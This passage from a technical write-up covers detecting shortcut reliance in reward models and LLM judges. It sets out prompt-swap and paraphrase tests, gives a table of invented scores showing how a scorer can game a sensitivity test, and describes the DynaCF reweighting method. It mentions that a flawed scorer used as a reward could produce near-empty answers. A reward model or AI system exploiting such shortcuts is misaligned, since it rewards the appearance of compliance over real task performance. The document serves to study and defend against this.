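5. **Swap which prompt is the original.** For half of the pairs, start from x2 and edit it to produce x1. Then compare two edited prompts with each other, which is where DAC-LLM fell to chance.

6. **Hold out types.** Leave one constraint type and one kind of edit, such as deletion, out of training, and test on them separately. Twenty pairs give a standard error of up to 11 points, so repeat this with different types held out and combine the results.

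The classifier in the first step matters because an untrained model may miss a cue that training would find. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a model on part of a test set with the crucial input removed, then testing it on the rest. On one benchmark of questions about videos, this raised a text-only model's score by 17.9 points.

It also helps to hide only the constraint and record which response the scorer prefers by default. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used this method to separate test items where a judge's default preference agreed with the stated criterion from those where it conflicted. Accuracy was lower on the conflicting items by an average of 26.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An overall average would have combined these with the agreeing items, which a judge can get right without reading the criterion.

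The phrase-only score from the third step is for diagnosis only. Using it as a reward could bring back the near-empty answers seen in LIFT.

### How a scorer can pass the sensitivity test and fail on paraphrases

Let x1 be "Describe Lisbon in under 50 words", x2 "Describe Lisbon in over 100 words" and x1′ "Using fewer than 50 words, describe Lisbon". As before, y1 has 35 words and y2 has 120. Here are invented scores from three scorers, with y1 first and y2 second:

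| | Correct scorer | Penalises every edited prompt | Recognises the prompt a response was written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores under x1 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 3 |
| Scores under x2 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |
| Scores under x1′ | 5, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Fall in y1's score from x1 to x2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four-cell difference for x1 and x2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fall in y1's score from x1 to x1′ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lead of y1 over y2 under x1′ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

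If researchers score only y1 under x1 and x2, all three scorers pass with the same margin. The second scorer subtracts two points for any edit to the instruction. The paraphrase reveals this because y1 loses two points there too, and the four-cell difference reveals it because the penalty cancels.

The third scorer is harder to detect. It gives a response 5 points under the exact prompt it was written for and 3 otherwise. It could do this if responses repeated phrases from their prompts, such as "In under 50 words:" as an opening line. It passes the four-cell test and ranks the responses correctly under both prompts without measuring length, and only the paraphrase reveals this.

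For a reward model, the last row is the safer paraphrase test, because an offset between prompts can't affect it.

### Measuring shortcuts while a reward model trains

An audit after training comes too late to change what the model learned. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind RRM) measures a reward model's reliance on surface features during training. It edits the preferred response and leaves the prompt and the rejected response unchanged, so it tests for shortcuts in responses, such as length and formatting.

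Rules remove headings, filler, repeated sentences or overconfident phrases from the preferred response. Automatic checks then discard versions that share too few words with the original and, in mathematics and code, versions that lose a number. At each training step, the current reward model scores what remains. If m is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one and mk is its lead after edit k, the sensitivity score is

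s = average of |m − mk| + μ × (share of edits for which mk < 0),

where μ sets the extra penalty for reversing the preference. The training example then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

For example, suppose the preferred response leads by 1.2 points, and removing its headings cuts the lead to 0.5. If this is the only edit, s is 0.7 and the example gets 0.3 of its usual weight. If the lead had stayed at 1.2, the example would have kept its full weight.

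On the hardest items in RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training took about 12% more computation.

Liu and colleagues got better results by updating the sensitivity scores continuously during training than by calculating them once beforehand. The smaller model's overall RM-Bench accuracy was 73.1% with continuous updates, 66.4% with a single calculation, and 69.0% with ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts, so its scores are poor predictors of which examples will teach them.

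They also added the edited responses as extra training pairs. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on the weight given to the extra pairs. In the caption experiments, by contrast, training on harmless edits helped. One possible reason for the difference is that DynaCF already reduces the weight of the examples that the extra pairs would correct.

DynaCF doesn't test whether a reward model overreacts to changes in the prompt, but the same calculation could do so if researchers measured the preferred response's lead under a prompt and under its paraphrase. They would need to apply the penalty only to paraphrases, because a changed word limit should often change the lead, and penalising that change would train the reward model to ignore the constraint.
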